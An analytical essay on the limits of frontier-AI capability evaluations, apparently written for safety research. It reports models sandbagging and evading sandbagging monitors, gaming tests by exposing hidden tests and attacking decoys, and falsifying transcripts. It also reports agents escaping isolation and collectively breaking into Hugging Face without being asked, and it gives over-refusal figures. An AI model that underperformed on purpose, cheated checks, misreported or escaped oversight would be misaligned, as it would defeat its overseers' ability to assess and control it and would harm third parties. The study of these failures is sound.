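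In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, to avoid having capabilities removed. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception, also found that GPT-5 was deceptive less often overall than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. By mid-2026, Apollo had tested GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the model's accuracy did not drop when Apollo gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly. But in a different sandbagging test, the model completely misunderstood the purpose of the evaluation in about 70% of samples. If a model doesn't understand what it could gain by failing, its honest performance is weak evidence of what it would do if it understood.

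Reflection AI measures the size of the effect by comparing a model's answers to the same question with and without an incentive to fail. It collects 30 responses of each kind and uses 18 of each to decide whether the incentive reliably changes the model's behaviour on that question. It uses the other 12 of each to score a monitor, a second model that checks the first one's output for signs of sandbagging. If Reflection used the same responses for both steps, it would tend to pick questions where accuracy had dropped by chance, and then mark the monitor down for missing sandbagging that never happened.

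Reflection keeps a question only if the difference is more than 1.96 standard errors. With 18 responses of each kind, a model that normally gets a question right every time would have to fail it at least four times, and one that normally gets it right nine times would have to drop to three or fewer. Light sandbagging would usually escape this filter, yet it may be enough to keep a model below a threshold. A model that could score 84% on a test with an 80% threshold would fall to 78% by deliberately missing about one in 14 of the questions it could answer. The comparison also can't detect a model that holds back equally with and without the incentive, because the two sets of answers would match.

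Whether monitors can catch sandbagging depends on the model. Reflection's monitor detected Beam's sandbagging with high accuracy. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was able to remain undetected when the company's researchers pushed it to underperform and evade monitoring. According to the full safety report, it could do this even against monitors designed to catch sandbagging. These tests show that Astra can hide a deliberate failure when told to, but not that it has chosen to do so on its own.

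OpenAI also says that nobody could tell conclusively from a model's actions alone whether it performed poorly on purpose. Evaluators therefore rely heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Astra can do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could. AISI's results suggest that the length of the tasks it can manage this way has grown about tenfold. So if Astra fails a test and the monitor finds nothing suspicious, evaluators should be less confident that it lacks the capability than they would be with a model whose reasoning they can follow. This doesn't weaken the evidence from tests that Astra passes, because sandbagging can't make a model look more capable than it is.

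### Awareness of being tested

A capability test isn't invalid just because the AI system knows it is being tested. A system that breaks into a simulated network has done so whether or not it recognised the simulation. Awareness matters if it changes what the system does. OpenAI distinguishes "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it, from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on that reasoning and undermines the result. OpenAI suggests treating tests in which models voice metagaming much like tests whose answers were in the training data.

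Evaluators usually measure awareness by counting how often a model mentions it in its written reasoning. In Apollo's tests, Astra did so in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 16%. These numbers are hard to compare because they evidently depend heavily on the tests and settings. The figure for the older GPT-5.5 was 43% in the tests reported with Sol but 27.7% in those reported with Astra, so Astra may not be two or three times as aware as Sol.

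Most of these tests measured propensities. In one, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo had tested Astra for only three days and found high rates of awareness, so it said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, which left the model undetermined in Carnap's terms.

OpenAI's method for refusals, which counts them all as possible misbehaviour, doesn't solve this problem. If a model voices awareness in half the runs, the upper estimate is at least 50%, which is too high to be useful. Evaluators can instead exclude the runs in which a model voices awareness. OpenAI did this in a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, in which Astra voiced awareness 9.6% of the time and Sol 2.8%. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol across all the tasks,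 and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model voiced awareness. Voiced awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage, although unvoiced awareness still could.

OpenAI notes that Sol's lower rate could mean that the model was less aware of being tested or that its awareness was less visible. One remedy is to measure how realistic the test is, which doesn't depend on what the tested model mentions. For the coding simulation, OpenAI showed pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated with Astra, to another model and asked it which was real. The model picked the simulated session 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time, so the simulation was fairly convincing, at least to that model.

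### Memorised answers and faulty tasks

A system can also pass a test without having the capability the test is meant to measure. One of OpenAI's tests for the High level in cybersecurity consists of 63 publicly available capture-the-flag challenges, chosen because an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7%. Choosing challenges this way doesn't rule out that a later model has read published solutions. If the protocol assumes that a system works out the answers itself but doesn't require a check, a system that remembers them counts as capable.

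Sol's score probably reflects skill, because Sol also solved all 22 medium and hard challenges in a set that Irregular, according to Reflection AI, has never released. Using unpublished tasks is the simplest way to turn the assumption into a condition that evaluators can check. Recent tasks also work, as in OpenAI's second set of browser flaws for Astra, but the same set may be no use for a model trained a year later.

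Faulty tasks can make test scores too high or too low. OpenAI reviewed one of its tests of AI research skills and found that some of the problems were unsolvable under the test conditions. If a tenth of the tasks in a test are impossible, a system can score at most 90% without cheating, which is too low to meet a threshold of 95%.

Impossible tasks may also encourage cheating. In AISI's cyber tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 15%. The behaviour was especially marked on one impossible task, where Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at AISI.

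Some newer protocols also check whether a model solved the task as intended. On ExploitGym, a model must retrieve a hidden string, and an AI judge must confirm that it used the intended flaw. OpenAI added decoys to some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, so that a model could find a second string by attacking a system outside its assignment. At maximum effort, Sol made a substantial attack on the decoys 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the tasks legitimately. Without the decoys, evaluators would have had to assume that models kept to their assignment or search the records for violations.

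### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating most clearly undermined a measurement in June 2026, when METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some cases the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

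METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task doesn't allow. The estimate depends almost entirely on how one treats those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What "capable" means under this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Completes the task within the rules when it could also break them |
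| Discarded | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Completes the task when it works within the rules |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Gets the scoring system to accept its work by any means |

The standard rule counts an attempt as a failure if the model cheated, even if it could have solved the task honestly and cheated because that was quicker. This suits someone who wants to hand work to the model and get an honest result, but it mixes what the model can do with what it is inclined to do.

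If cheating counts as success, a model is "capable" whenever it passes the checks. A horizon of 270 hours would then represent nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, though the model may have done very little of that work. In the terms used for dispositions, cheating is a mimic of software skill. A model that cheats by finding and exploiting a bug in its test environment has, however, shown a small amount of hacking skill.

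Discarding attempts that break the rules comes closest to a reduction sentence. It makes working within the rules part of T, so an attempt that breaks them counts neither for nor against the system having the capability. Harding and Sharadin would treat outputs that aren't directed at the task the same way. For GPT-5.6 Sol, however, discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

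Discarding attempts in which the model cheated can also bias the estimate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves four honestly, fails two honestly and cheats successfully on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 67% if the evaluator discards those attempts. If the model had worked honestly every time, its rate could have been anywhere from 40% to 80%. The 67% estimate is right only if the model would have done as well on the four tasks where it cheated as on the other six, and it is too high if the model mostly cheats when it is stuck.

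METR had set its scoring rule in advance, so its protocol, read literally, gave Sol a result of 11.3 hours. According to Transformer, that puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview. METR declined to treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Even the lowest depends on how much cheating METR detected, because undetected cheating attempts count as successes.

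METR still reached a judgement about risk, but it did so from other evidence. Benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but it also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.)

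METR thinks the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Evaluators could therefore fix the bugs Sol exploited, state the rules more explicitly and rerun the long tasks. That would supply some of the missing honest attempts, unless Sol found new ways to cheat.

### Whether enough elicitation makes a failure informative

Evaluators have a good reply to most of these doubts about failures. They can turn off the safeguards, use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, build the best scaffold they can and let the system run for days. If it still fails, it very probably lacks the capability. In symbols, let T⁺(x) mean that the evaluators brought out the best performance of system x:

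T⁺(x) → (not R(x) → not Cap(x))

OpenAI used this kind of argument in June 2026 to classify GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical in cybersecurity. It had the model look for flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers, in compute-heavy runs lasting several days. Sol found promising flaws and sometimes gained partial control of a program, but it never produced a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI could see that Sol fell short because it was poor at judging which crashes were worth pursuing and at turning them into attacks. This explanation is much better evidence than a low score because it identifies a missing skill.

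The argument still depends on T⁺. "The evaluators brought out the system's best performance" is a claim about what the system would do under other conditions, so it needs its own test. The evaluators could keep improving the scaffold until the score stops rising, but a plateau shows only that the methods they tried have stopped helping. They could ask a second team to try, but both teams may lack the same idea. They could also train a model to hide a skill they know it has, then check whether their methods recover it. This tests the methods directly, but applying the result to a new system means assuming that any skill it has is no better hidden. Testing that assumption would require another method, and someone could question whether that method is adequate too.

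This regress is a problem mainly for negative verdicts, because a success still counts if the scaffold was poor. GPT-5.6 Sol completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, and AISI concluded that it could attack at least small company networks with weak security if it already had access and someone directed it to attack. AISI didn't have to show that its elicitation was sufficient. Evaluators do have to show that a success is genuine, and they can miss a memorised answer or a hidden shortcut. But they have a particular solution to examine, and they can check whether the system succeeds again on a new task.

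Barnett and Thiergart suggest that, for deliberate misuse, the regress might stop when evaluators can elicit more from a model than attackers can, even if they don't find the limit of what it can do. Evaluators can give themselves large advantages, such as using a version without safety training and training it further, while the public has only monitored access. The condition then becomes "more effective elicitation than any likely attacker can manage", which evaluators can support with evidence about attackers' skills and budgets. That evidence will go out of date as methods improve. It is also much weaker for an openly published model, because attackers then have most of the same advantages.

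When a model might cause harm by acting on its own, there is no attacker whose results evaluators could aim to beat, so they would have to get close to the true limit of the model's abilities. They could fail because they don't know the right method or because the model underperforms on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart say it is currently unclear how anyone could justify assuming that evaluators had succeeded. They want developers to publish such assumptions and the reasons for them so that outside experts can review them.

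METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how the regress could affect later models. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would have to know how well the monitoring works to tell a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour. METR thinks they can't establish this in an ordinary pre-release test without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

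## Systems the protocol was never applied to

To use a verdict, people have to know which system it covers. In June 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol below its Critical level in cybersecurity. In July, agents running Sol joined agents running an unreleased model in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Whether this conflicts with the June verdict depends on whether OpenAI had tested Sol's weights, Sol in a particular scaffold, or a single copy of Sol working alone.

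### Which features belong to the system

Harding and Sharadin start from the core of a language model, a function that takes a list of tokens and scores every possible next token. By itself this function can't attack a network or even write a sentence. It needs a procedure for splitting text into tokens and another for using the scores to choose the next token, and developers usually add tools, standing instructions and content filters. Evaluators have to decide which of these belong to the model and which are background conditions.

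Under Harding and Sharadin's "fixed point" rule, a feature belongs to the model to the extent that it stays the same in every evaluation of the model. If some evaluators switch the content filter off, the filter is a background condition. Since evaluators vary almost everything around the core function, Harding and Sharadin identify the model with that function. They make an exception for very complex scaffolding, such as software that chains many model calls together, which they would count as creating a new model.

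What counts as part of a system can be regarded as largely a convention, to be judged by its usefulness. For dangerous capabilities, a drawback of counting whatever evaluators hold fixed is that the answer depends on their habits. If every laboratory tested a model in the same scaffold, the scaffold would count as part of the model, although an attacker could replace it in an afternoon. A more useful rule for safety might be to treat a feature as part of the system only if the people one is worried about can't change it. Under that rule, the system includes the filter when the worry is an ordinary customer, but almost nothing when the worry is a thief with a copy of the weights, who can retrain even those.

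The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) generally uses "model" to mean all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. When a developer compares two models, however, "model" means a single version.

### Changes that may produce an untested system

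Training often continues while evaluators work, so the released model may be a later checkpoint (saved version) than the one they tested. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers are exploring ways to test a nearby checkpoint and then use automated measures to confirm that later changes were small, but these techniques are not yet reliable.

Developers can deliberately test a different model from the one they release by fine-tuning it, or training it further for a particular purpose. The Forum describes versions that developers keep only for assessment, which refuse less often and sometimes have extra training in the capability of concern. Strictly speaking, nobody has then tested the released model. A low score for the assessment version suggests that the released model also lacks the capability only if the extra training did not damage the assessment version's other skills.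 Evaluators can check this by giving both versions the same harmless tasks.

A new scaffold or a larger budget can change a model's test result without changing its weights, as larger budgets did on AISI's cyber ranges. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's Code requires developers to bring out a model's capabilities in practice, including when the model is integrated into other systems. Developers can't do this for systems their customers have not built yet. The Forum suggests treating results as valid for a limited time, because people keep finding better prompts and tools after release.

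GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on CyberGym without safeguards and 0% with them. Under the fixed-point rule, both scores belong to one model, because OpenAI varied the safeguards between runs. If systems are instead distinguished by what an attacker can change, the filtered product and the bare weights are two systems with one score each.

Running many copies can matter even more if the copies share what they learn. Suppose an attack has three steps, and each copy gets one try at each step with a 10% chance of success. A single copy has a 0.1% chance of completing the attack. With 20 isolated copies, the chance that at least one completes it is about 2%. If the copies share every solution, each step needs only one success among 20 tries, which has an 88% chance, so the group has a 68% chance of completing the attack (0.88³). An evaluator who tested copies one at a time would have little reason to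 expect such a high success rate from the group.

Attackers can also combine different models. The Forum gives the example of pairing a model that is good at ideas but poor at implementation with one that has the opposite strengths. Twenty models make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so evaluators can test only a few of the combinations.

A person working with a model is also a different system from the model alone. Harding and Sharadin distinguish "the model can create malware" from "inexperienced programmers can create malware using the model", and note that the second could be true when the first is false. CSIS lists the user's expertise, along with prompts, tools, scaffolds and time, among the factors that substantially affect performance. It recommends that government agencies buying frontier systems require reassessment after material changes in a model's performance. But detecting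 such a change requires measuring performance, so a workable rule would need a trigger that is visible without testing, such as new weights or a new tool.

### Extending a verdict to an untested relative

Evaluators can't test all these systems, so they extend verdicts by assuming a law, much as Carnap did for his burnt match. If they have found that system y lacks a capability, and x is related to y in a certain way, they conclude that x lacks it too:

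Related(x, y) → (not Cap(y) → not Cap(x))

The untested system may belong to the same family as a tested one. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the hypothetical example of a developer that trains three models together, such as Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. If the developer can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it has a case for relying on the Opus finding for Sonnet too. This assumes that a smaller model in the family can do nothing dangerous that the largest can't. The assumption is plausible when the models differ only in size, but it would fail if the developer gave Sonnet extra training in exploiting software, perhaps to sell it as a cheap security tool.

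After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI applied similar reasoning to an unreleased model that had shown a capability, and stopped training and running both that model and the models derived from it. But OpenAI also stresses that another internal model, which regained administrator access to one of the company's own services on 19 July, was distinct from Astra. Both came from the same family, but they had different post-training (the later stage of training), which shapes much of a model's behaviour. Different post-training is a better reason to expect different propensities than different capabilities. If Harding and Sharadin are right that training on preferences mostly changes whether a model tries, two models from one family could behave differently and still have much the same skills. Other kinds of post-training can add skills, however, so belonging to the same family doesn't establish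 that two models have the same capabilities.

Developers also rely on general capability scores, comparing a new model with one already tested more fully. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment. The assumption is that dangerous skills rise with general ability and vary little among models with the same general score.

A calculation shows how much that variation matters. Suppose cyber skill and general score are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.8. Suppose also that the tested reference model has exactly the cyber skill its general score predicts, and that the danger threshold is one standard deviation of cyber skill above that level.

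| General score of the new model, compared with the reference | Chance that it is better at cyber-offence than the reference | Chance that it is above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation lower | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 lower | 25% | 1% |
| Equal | 50% | 5% |
| 0.5 higher | 75% | 16% |

A model somewhat weaker overall than the reference model has a one-in-four chance of being the better attacker, but it is unlikely to be above a threshold that the reference model is well below. If the reference model were right at the threshold, the first column of percentages would apply. This fits the Forum's advice that a developer may accept modest gains over a tested model if that model is far from the threshold, but that extrapolation becomes less reliable close to it.

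Using these percentages also assumes that the new model is a typical one. A small model trained mainly to find and exploit flaws could have a low general score but high cyber skill. The Forum also says that a model that gains a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need its own assessment even if it looks weaker on traditional benchmarks.

The EU's Code combines several of these comparisons. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for one particular risk, if:

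- it doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm;
- the new model's scores on relevant, up-to-date, "light-weight" benchmarks are all equal to or below those of the reference, within a negligible margin of error (the developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk); and
- it knows of no difference between the models, for example in architecture, capabilities or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

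The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information about the reference. In return, it doesn't need independent outside evaluators to assess the new model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). It is also exempt from publishing summaries of its framework and its report on the model, according to EU Artificial Intelligence Act's online guide, *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

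The assumption is that a difference in danger would appear either in the benchmark scores or in something the developer knows about. It could fail if two models had equal scores but the developer had trained one to collaborate with copies of itself. Benchmarks that run one copy at a time would not detect the difference. The developer would know about the training, but might not foresee what hundreds of collaborating copies could do.

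The choice of reference model is another weakness. A model released after the European Commission published the Code can serve as a reference only if it has passed the full risk assessment. A model already on the market by then qualifies without one if the developer knows enough about it and nobody has reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A developer could therefore compare a new model with an older one that no evaluator had tested for the relevant capability. The absence of known harm, especially after years of wide use, is some evidence about the older model, but it isn't a test result.

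### The break-in at Hugging Face

Evaluators may also learn about a capability from what a system does outside the terms of any test. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Each was supposed to work in isolation, without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its products.

Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining what followed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were accidentally impossible because the specified flaw could not be exploited. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

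OpenAI reports that agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service. Without being asked to, they then attacked Hugging Face, using login credentials that other people had exposed online and flaws in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling a single worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

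The evidence that this happened is strong, although parts of the record are unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it checked, and it relied heavily on AI agents, which often make mistakes, to read the material. But Hugging Face's records don't depend on the agents' transcripts. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. It had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI later found, and its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server.

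These runs didn't meet ExploitGym's test conditions. The agents weren't isolated from each other or from the internet, and many had tasks that no system could solve. An agent that helped take over several groups of machines could therefore have scored zero. It could also have passed by cheating. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden strings they were supposed to retrieve, but they doubted this would be enough because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not switched on that check. Neither a zero nor a pass would have shown whether the agent could break into a real company.

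### What a reduction sentence for real-world conduct would say

Under a strict operational definition based on ExploitGym, the break-in can't count, because attacking Hugging Face is a different operation from running ExploitGym. No one could responsibly repeat the attack to check the result, either.

Carnap's method is more flexible, because a reduction sentence doesn't require that anyone arranged the test condition. He distinguished statements that people know how to test from statements that they can only confirm if the right events happen to occur. Let W(x) mean that system x acts on a network that people use for real work, with its usual defences running and no person directing the steps. Let B(x) mean that x gains administrator control of that network without permission. The sentence would be:

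W(x) → (B(x) → Cap(x))

The definition can't use the two-way version, W(x) → (Cap(x) ↔ B(x)), because that would count every AI agent that works on a company's network and has never attacked it as not capable. Most agents don't break into networks because nobody has asked them to and they have no reason to try. Even the roughly 500 agents that used the message board without joining the attack may have been just as able as those that joined, and some may have finished their runs before it began.

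Combined with a two-way sentence for ExploitGym, this sentence implies that any system that takes the test and also breaks into a real network must pass the test. An agent given an impossible task could break into a network and still fail, which would contradict this. The evaluator would then have to add "the task is solvable" to the test conditions or stop treating failure as evidence that a system lacks the capability. Both changes are sensible, and the first would be a good idea even if the break-in had never happened.

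Someone who writes the sentence after the event can choose T and R to fit the outcome. This would have been a serious problem in the novice biology trial, but it matters less here because a group without the skill is very unlikely to complete a long attack by luck. Suppose such a group had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, and there were a thousand equally unlikely feats that people would have reported instead. Its chance of achieving at least one of them would still be only about one in a thousand.

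The attack happened once, which is little evidence of how reliably the agents could repeat it. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a general ability, such as being able to hit home runs, from being able to hit one on the next pitch, and they normally require reliable success for a general ability. They also accept that for some harmful capabilities, the model succeeding in a single situation may be enough for concern. Breaking into a company's network is plausibly one of these, since it harms the victim even if the attacker could never do it again.

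It is harder to decide whether x stands for a single agent or the whole group. OpenAI attributes the achievement to "the collective", and METR found that agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some agents ran experiments that might make them fail their own tasks but gave the others useful information. So the sentence classifies the group as capable but leaves each agent's capability undetermined. To find out how much the cooperation added, evaluators could run the same number of copies on the same tasks in a sealed network, first with a shared message board and then without one.

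The group also contained two models, Sol and an unreleased model that drove most of the attack. The unreleased model was about the same size as Sol, but OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for collaboration among agents. Sol's confirmed part was smaller. One Sol agent reproduced an exploit from the attack and ran code on a different worker, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to reach further. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding in June that Sol, on its own, never turned the flaws it found in hardened software into a complete working exploit. OpenAI had not tested Sol as part of a large group that shared a stronger model's discoveries, so the June verdict did not cover the system that attacked Hugging Face.

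The wording of OpenAI's Critical level doesn't clearly cover that system either. The break-in matches most of the level's condition about new attack strategies against hardened targets. A company may not count as a hardened target if some of its users' credentials are exposed online, although OpenAI describes the systems the agents attacked as hardened production environments. But the condition refers to "a model", and the attacker was several hundred agents running two models. Anyone who can afford to run that many agents could assemble a similar group, so a threshold based only on what one copy does alone would leave out a system that an attacker could use.

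## How decisions are made about unclassified systems

An evaluator can find that a system has a dangerous capability, find that it lacks the capability, or leave it unclassified. In each case, the company that built the system has to decide whether to release it and which safeguards to apply. At each threshold, this decision usually has only two possible outcomes, because the stricter safeguards either apply or don't. A company with no rule for unclassified systems still ends up with one of these outcomes, usually by continuing as before.

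There are two simple defaults:

- Presumed present: the safeguards apply unless evaluators have shown that the system lacks the capability.
- Presumed absent: the safeguards apply only if evaluators have shown that the system has the capability.

The two default rules differ only in whether they treat unclassified systems as capable or as not capable. They match two explicit definitions that Carnap rejected, one of which counts every untested system as capable and the other as not capable. Unlike adopting one of those definitions, following a default rule doesn't involve claiming that a system has or lacks the capability, so a company can apply safeguards to a model while recording its capability as undetermined.

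Read literally, the first default would require safeguards for any system that hasn't been tested for cyber-offence, even a pocket calculator. In practice, companies exclude such cases by comparing systems. For example, they clear a model that is weaker than one they have already cleared.

### Precautionary classifications in 2025 and 2026

Leading developers have often presumed that a model had a capability once it came close to a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which has stricter protections against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models had crossed the threshold for these protections. It could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, though it had not found that the model had crossed the threshold.

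OpenAI followed the same approach in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. The company treated the system as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity, also as a precaution. It was the first model OpenAI had treated as High in that field.

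A precautionary classification can last a long time. More than a year after ChatGPT agent's release, OpenAI still described Astra's High classification in biology as precautionary and said that further laboratory studies might change it. Once the safeguards are in place, a company has less reason to pay for such a study, because the only practical effect of a new classification might be to remove them.

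OpenAI was less cautious about the Critical level in biology. It gave Astra four tests of biological design and prediction, found all four results below its indicative thresholds, and concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical. Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 on predicting how well variants of a virus shell package genetic material, and at best 0.45 against 0.75 on ranking how well certain bat coronaviruses enter cells. But OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and says its evaluations show only a lower bound on what a model can do. A strict presumption that a model has the capability would require stronger evidence to rule it out.

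OpenAI had better grounds for placing GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, below Critical in cybersecurity. Sol exploited at most 5.5% of the recent browser-engine flaws, compared with 31.5% for Astra, and showed no clear improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators could interpret Sol's low score by comparing it with that of a model they had already judged Critical. In biology they had no such model. But they can learn little from the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol about large groups of cooperating agents, which OpenAI's June verdict on that model did not cover.

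### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra. It cited expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days but published no scores. On 18 August, it still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, it said it had gathered more evidence and run additional evaluations, and it published results.

The most important evidence came from the expert-led sessions. OpenAI allowed the experts to supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but not to give it ideas or influence the direction of its research. Astra first broke out of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the production version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. This second run addressed the possible objection that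 the target was not fully hardened. Astra also produced a working exploit against the operating system within 12 hours.

It isn't clear how much of this was new. OpenAI gives no dates for the sessions, so some could be among the expert assessments it cited on 7 August. Its refreshed browser-engine test covers vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August, which suggests it finished at least part of that test after its first statement.

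Evidence from outside the company was mixed. Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it failed against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group. An evaluator with only Irregular's results could reasonably have left Astra unclassified. The change of verdict probably reflected both new evidence and a greater willingness to draw a conclusion from the evidence as a whole.

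OpenAI had tightened its safeguards before it announced that Astra was Critical. By 18 August, it already required its strictest security controls for all work involving Astra, and monitoring whenever Astra used tools. After putting new security requirements in place, it restarted a large paused training run on 28 August, four days before the announcement. For internal development, the main effect of classifying Astra as Critical was probably that further tests could no longer clear it and let OpenAI relax the controls.

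### Counting the errors

Suppose evaluators examine 100 systems, five of which have a dangerous capability. They classify 80 correctly, two as having the capability and 78 as lacking it. The other 20 are unclassified, and three of those have the capability.

| Rule for the 20 unclassified systems | Systems under safeguards | Needlessly restricted | Capable but without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
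| Presumed present | 22 | 17 | 0 |
| Presumed absent | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| One more test, right 90% of the time | 6.4 on average | 1.7 on average | 0.3 on average |

Presuming absence leads to the wrong safeguards for only three of the 100 systems, compared with 17 for presuming presence, but those three are among the five dangerous ones. Of the unclassified systems, 15% are capable, compared with 2.5% of the classified ones. A difference like this is plausible in practice because systems close to a threshold are harder to classify.

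The better default depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *K* be the cost of restricting a system needlessly, and *L* the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if the system is capable. Presuming presence is cheaper if 3*L* is greater than 17*K*, which means that *L* must be more than about 5.7 times *K*. More generally, if *p* is the probability that an unclassified system is capable, safeguards are worth their cost when:

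*p* > *K* / (*K* + *L*)

Suppose each needless restriction costs $100 million. If the harm is an attack costing $200 billion, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm, presuming that an unclassified system has the capability is worth the cost if safeguards reduce the chance of such an attack by about 0.3 percentage points for each capable system. If the harm is a $1 billion fraud, safeguards would have to reduce its chance by about 57 percentage points. So it could be justified to presume that the same 20 systems have one capability and lack another.

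In practice, nobody would know that exactly three of the 20 systems are capable. A company could estimate the proportion from earlier unclassified systems, but only if it kept testing them after applying the safeguards.

### The case for each default

One reason to presume that an unclassified system has the capability is that some mistakes are irreversible. A company can lift a restriction later, but it can't undo an attack or recall model weights that people have downloaded. This presumption also gives developers a reason to pay for better tests, because an undecided result brings stricter safeguards. If an undecided result brought no new safeguards, developers would benefit from weak tests. Developers also bear much of the burden of restrictions, while other people suffer much of the harm from an attack, so a developer left to choose for itself may put too little weight on *L*.

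OpenAI uses a presumption of this kind in its internal monitoring. If the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This seems sensible, because a mistaken pause usually does much less harm than letting an attack continue.

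But needless restriction can waste computation and delay work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the inference (the running of models) it monitored. Eleven days after the first statement on Astra, a significant number of training and evaluation jobs were still on hold. The company prioritized safety and alignment work when moving to the new secure environments, which suggests that the precautions had also delayed some research meant to make models safer.

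Users also lose legitimate help because of a precaution against a capability that OpenAI hasn't established in Astra. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 4.7% of harmless biology requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refused more of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, 82.9% compared with 66.2%.

In cybersecurity, restrictions can make defenders' work harder. Security teams often write a small working exploit to check whether a flaw is serious. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under its standard restrictions and 92% with the access that OpenAI gives approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

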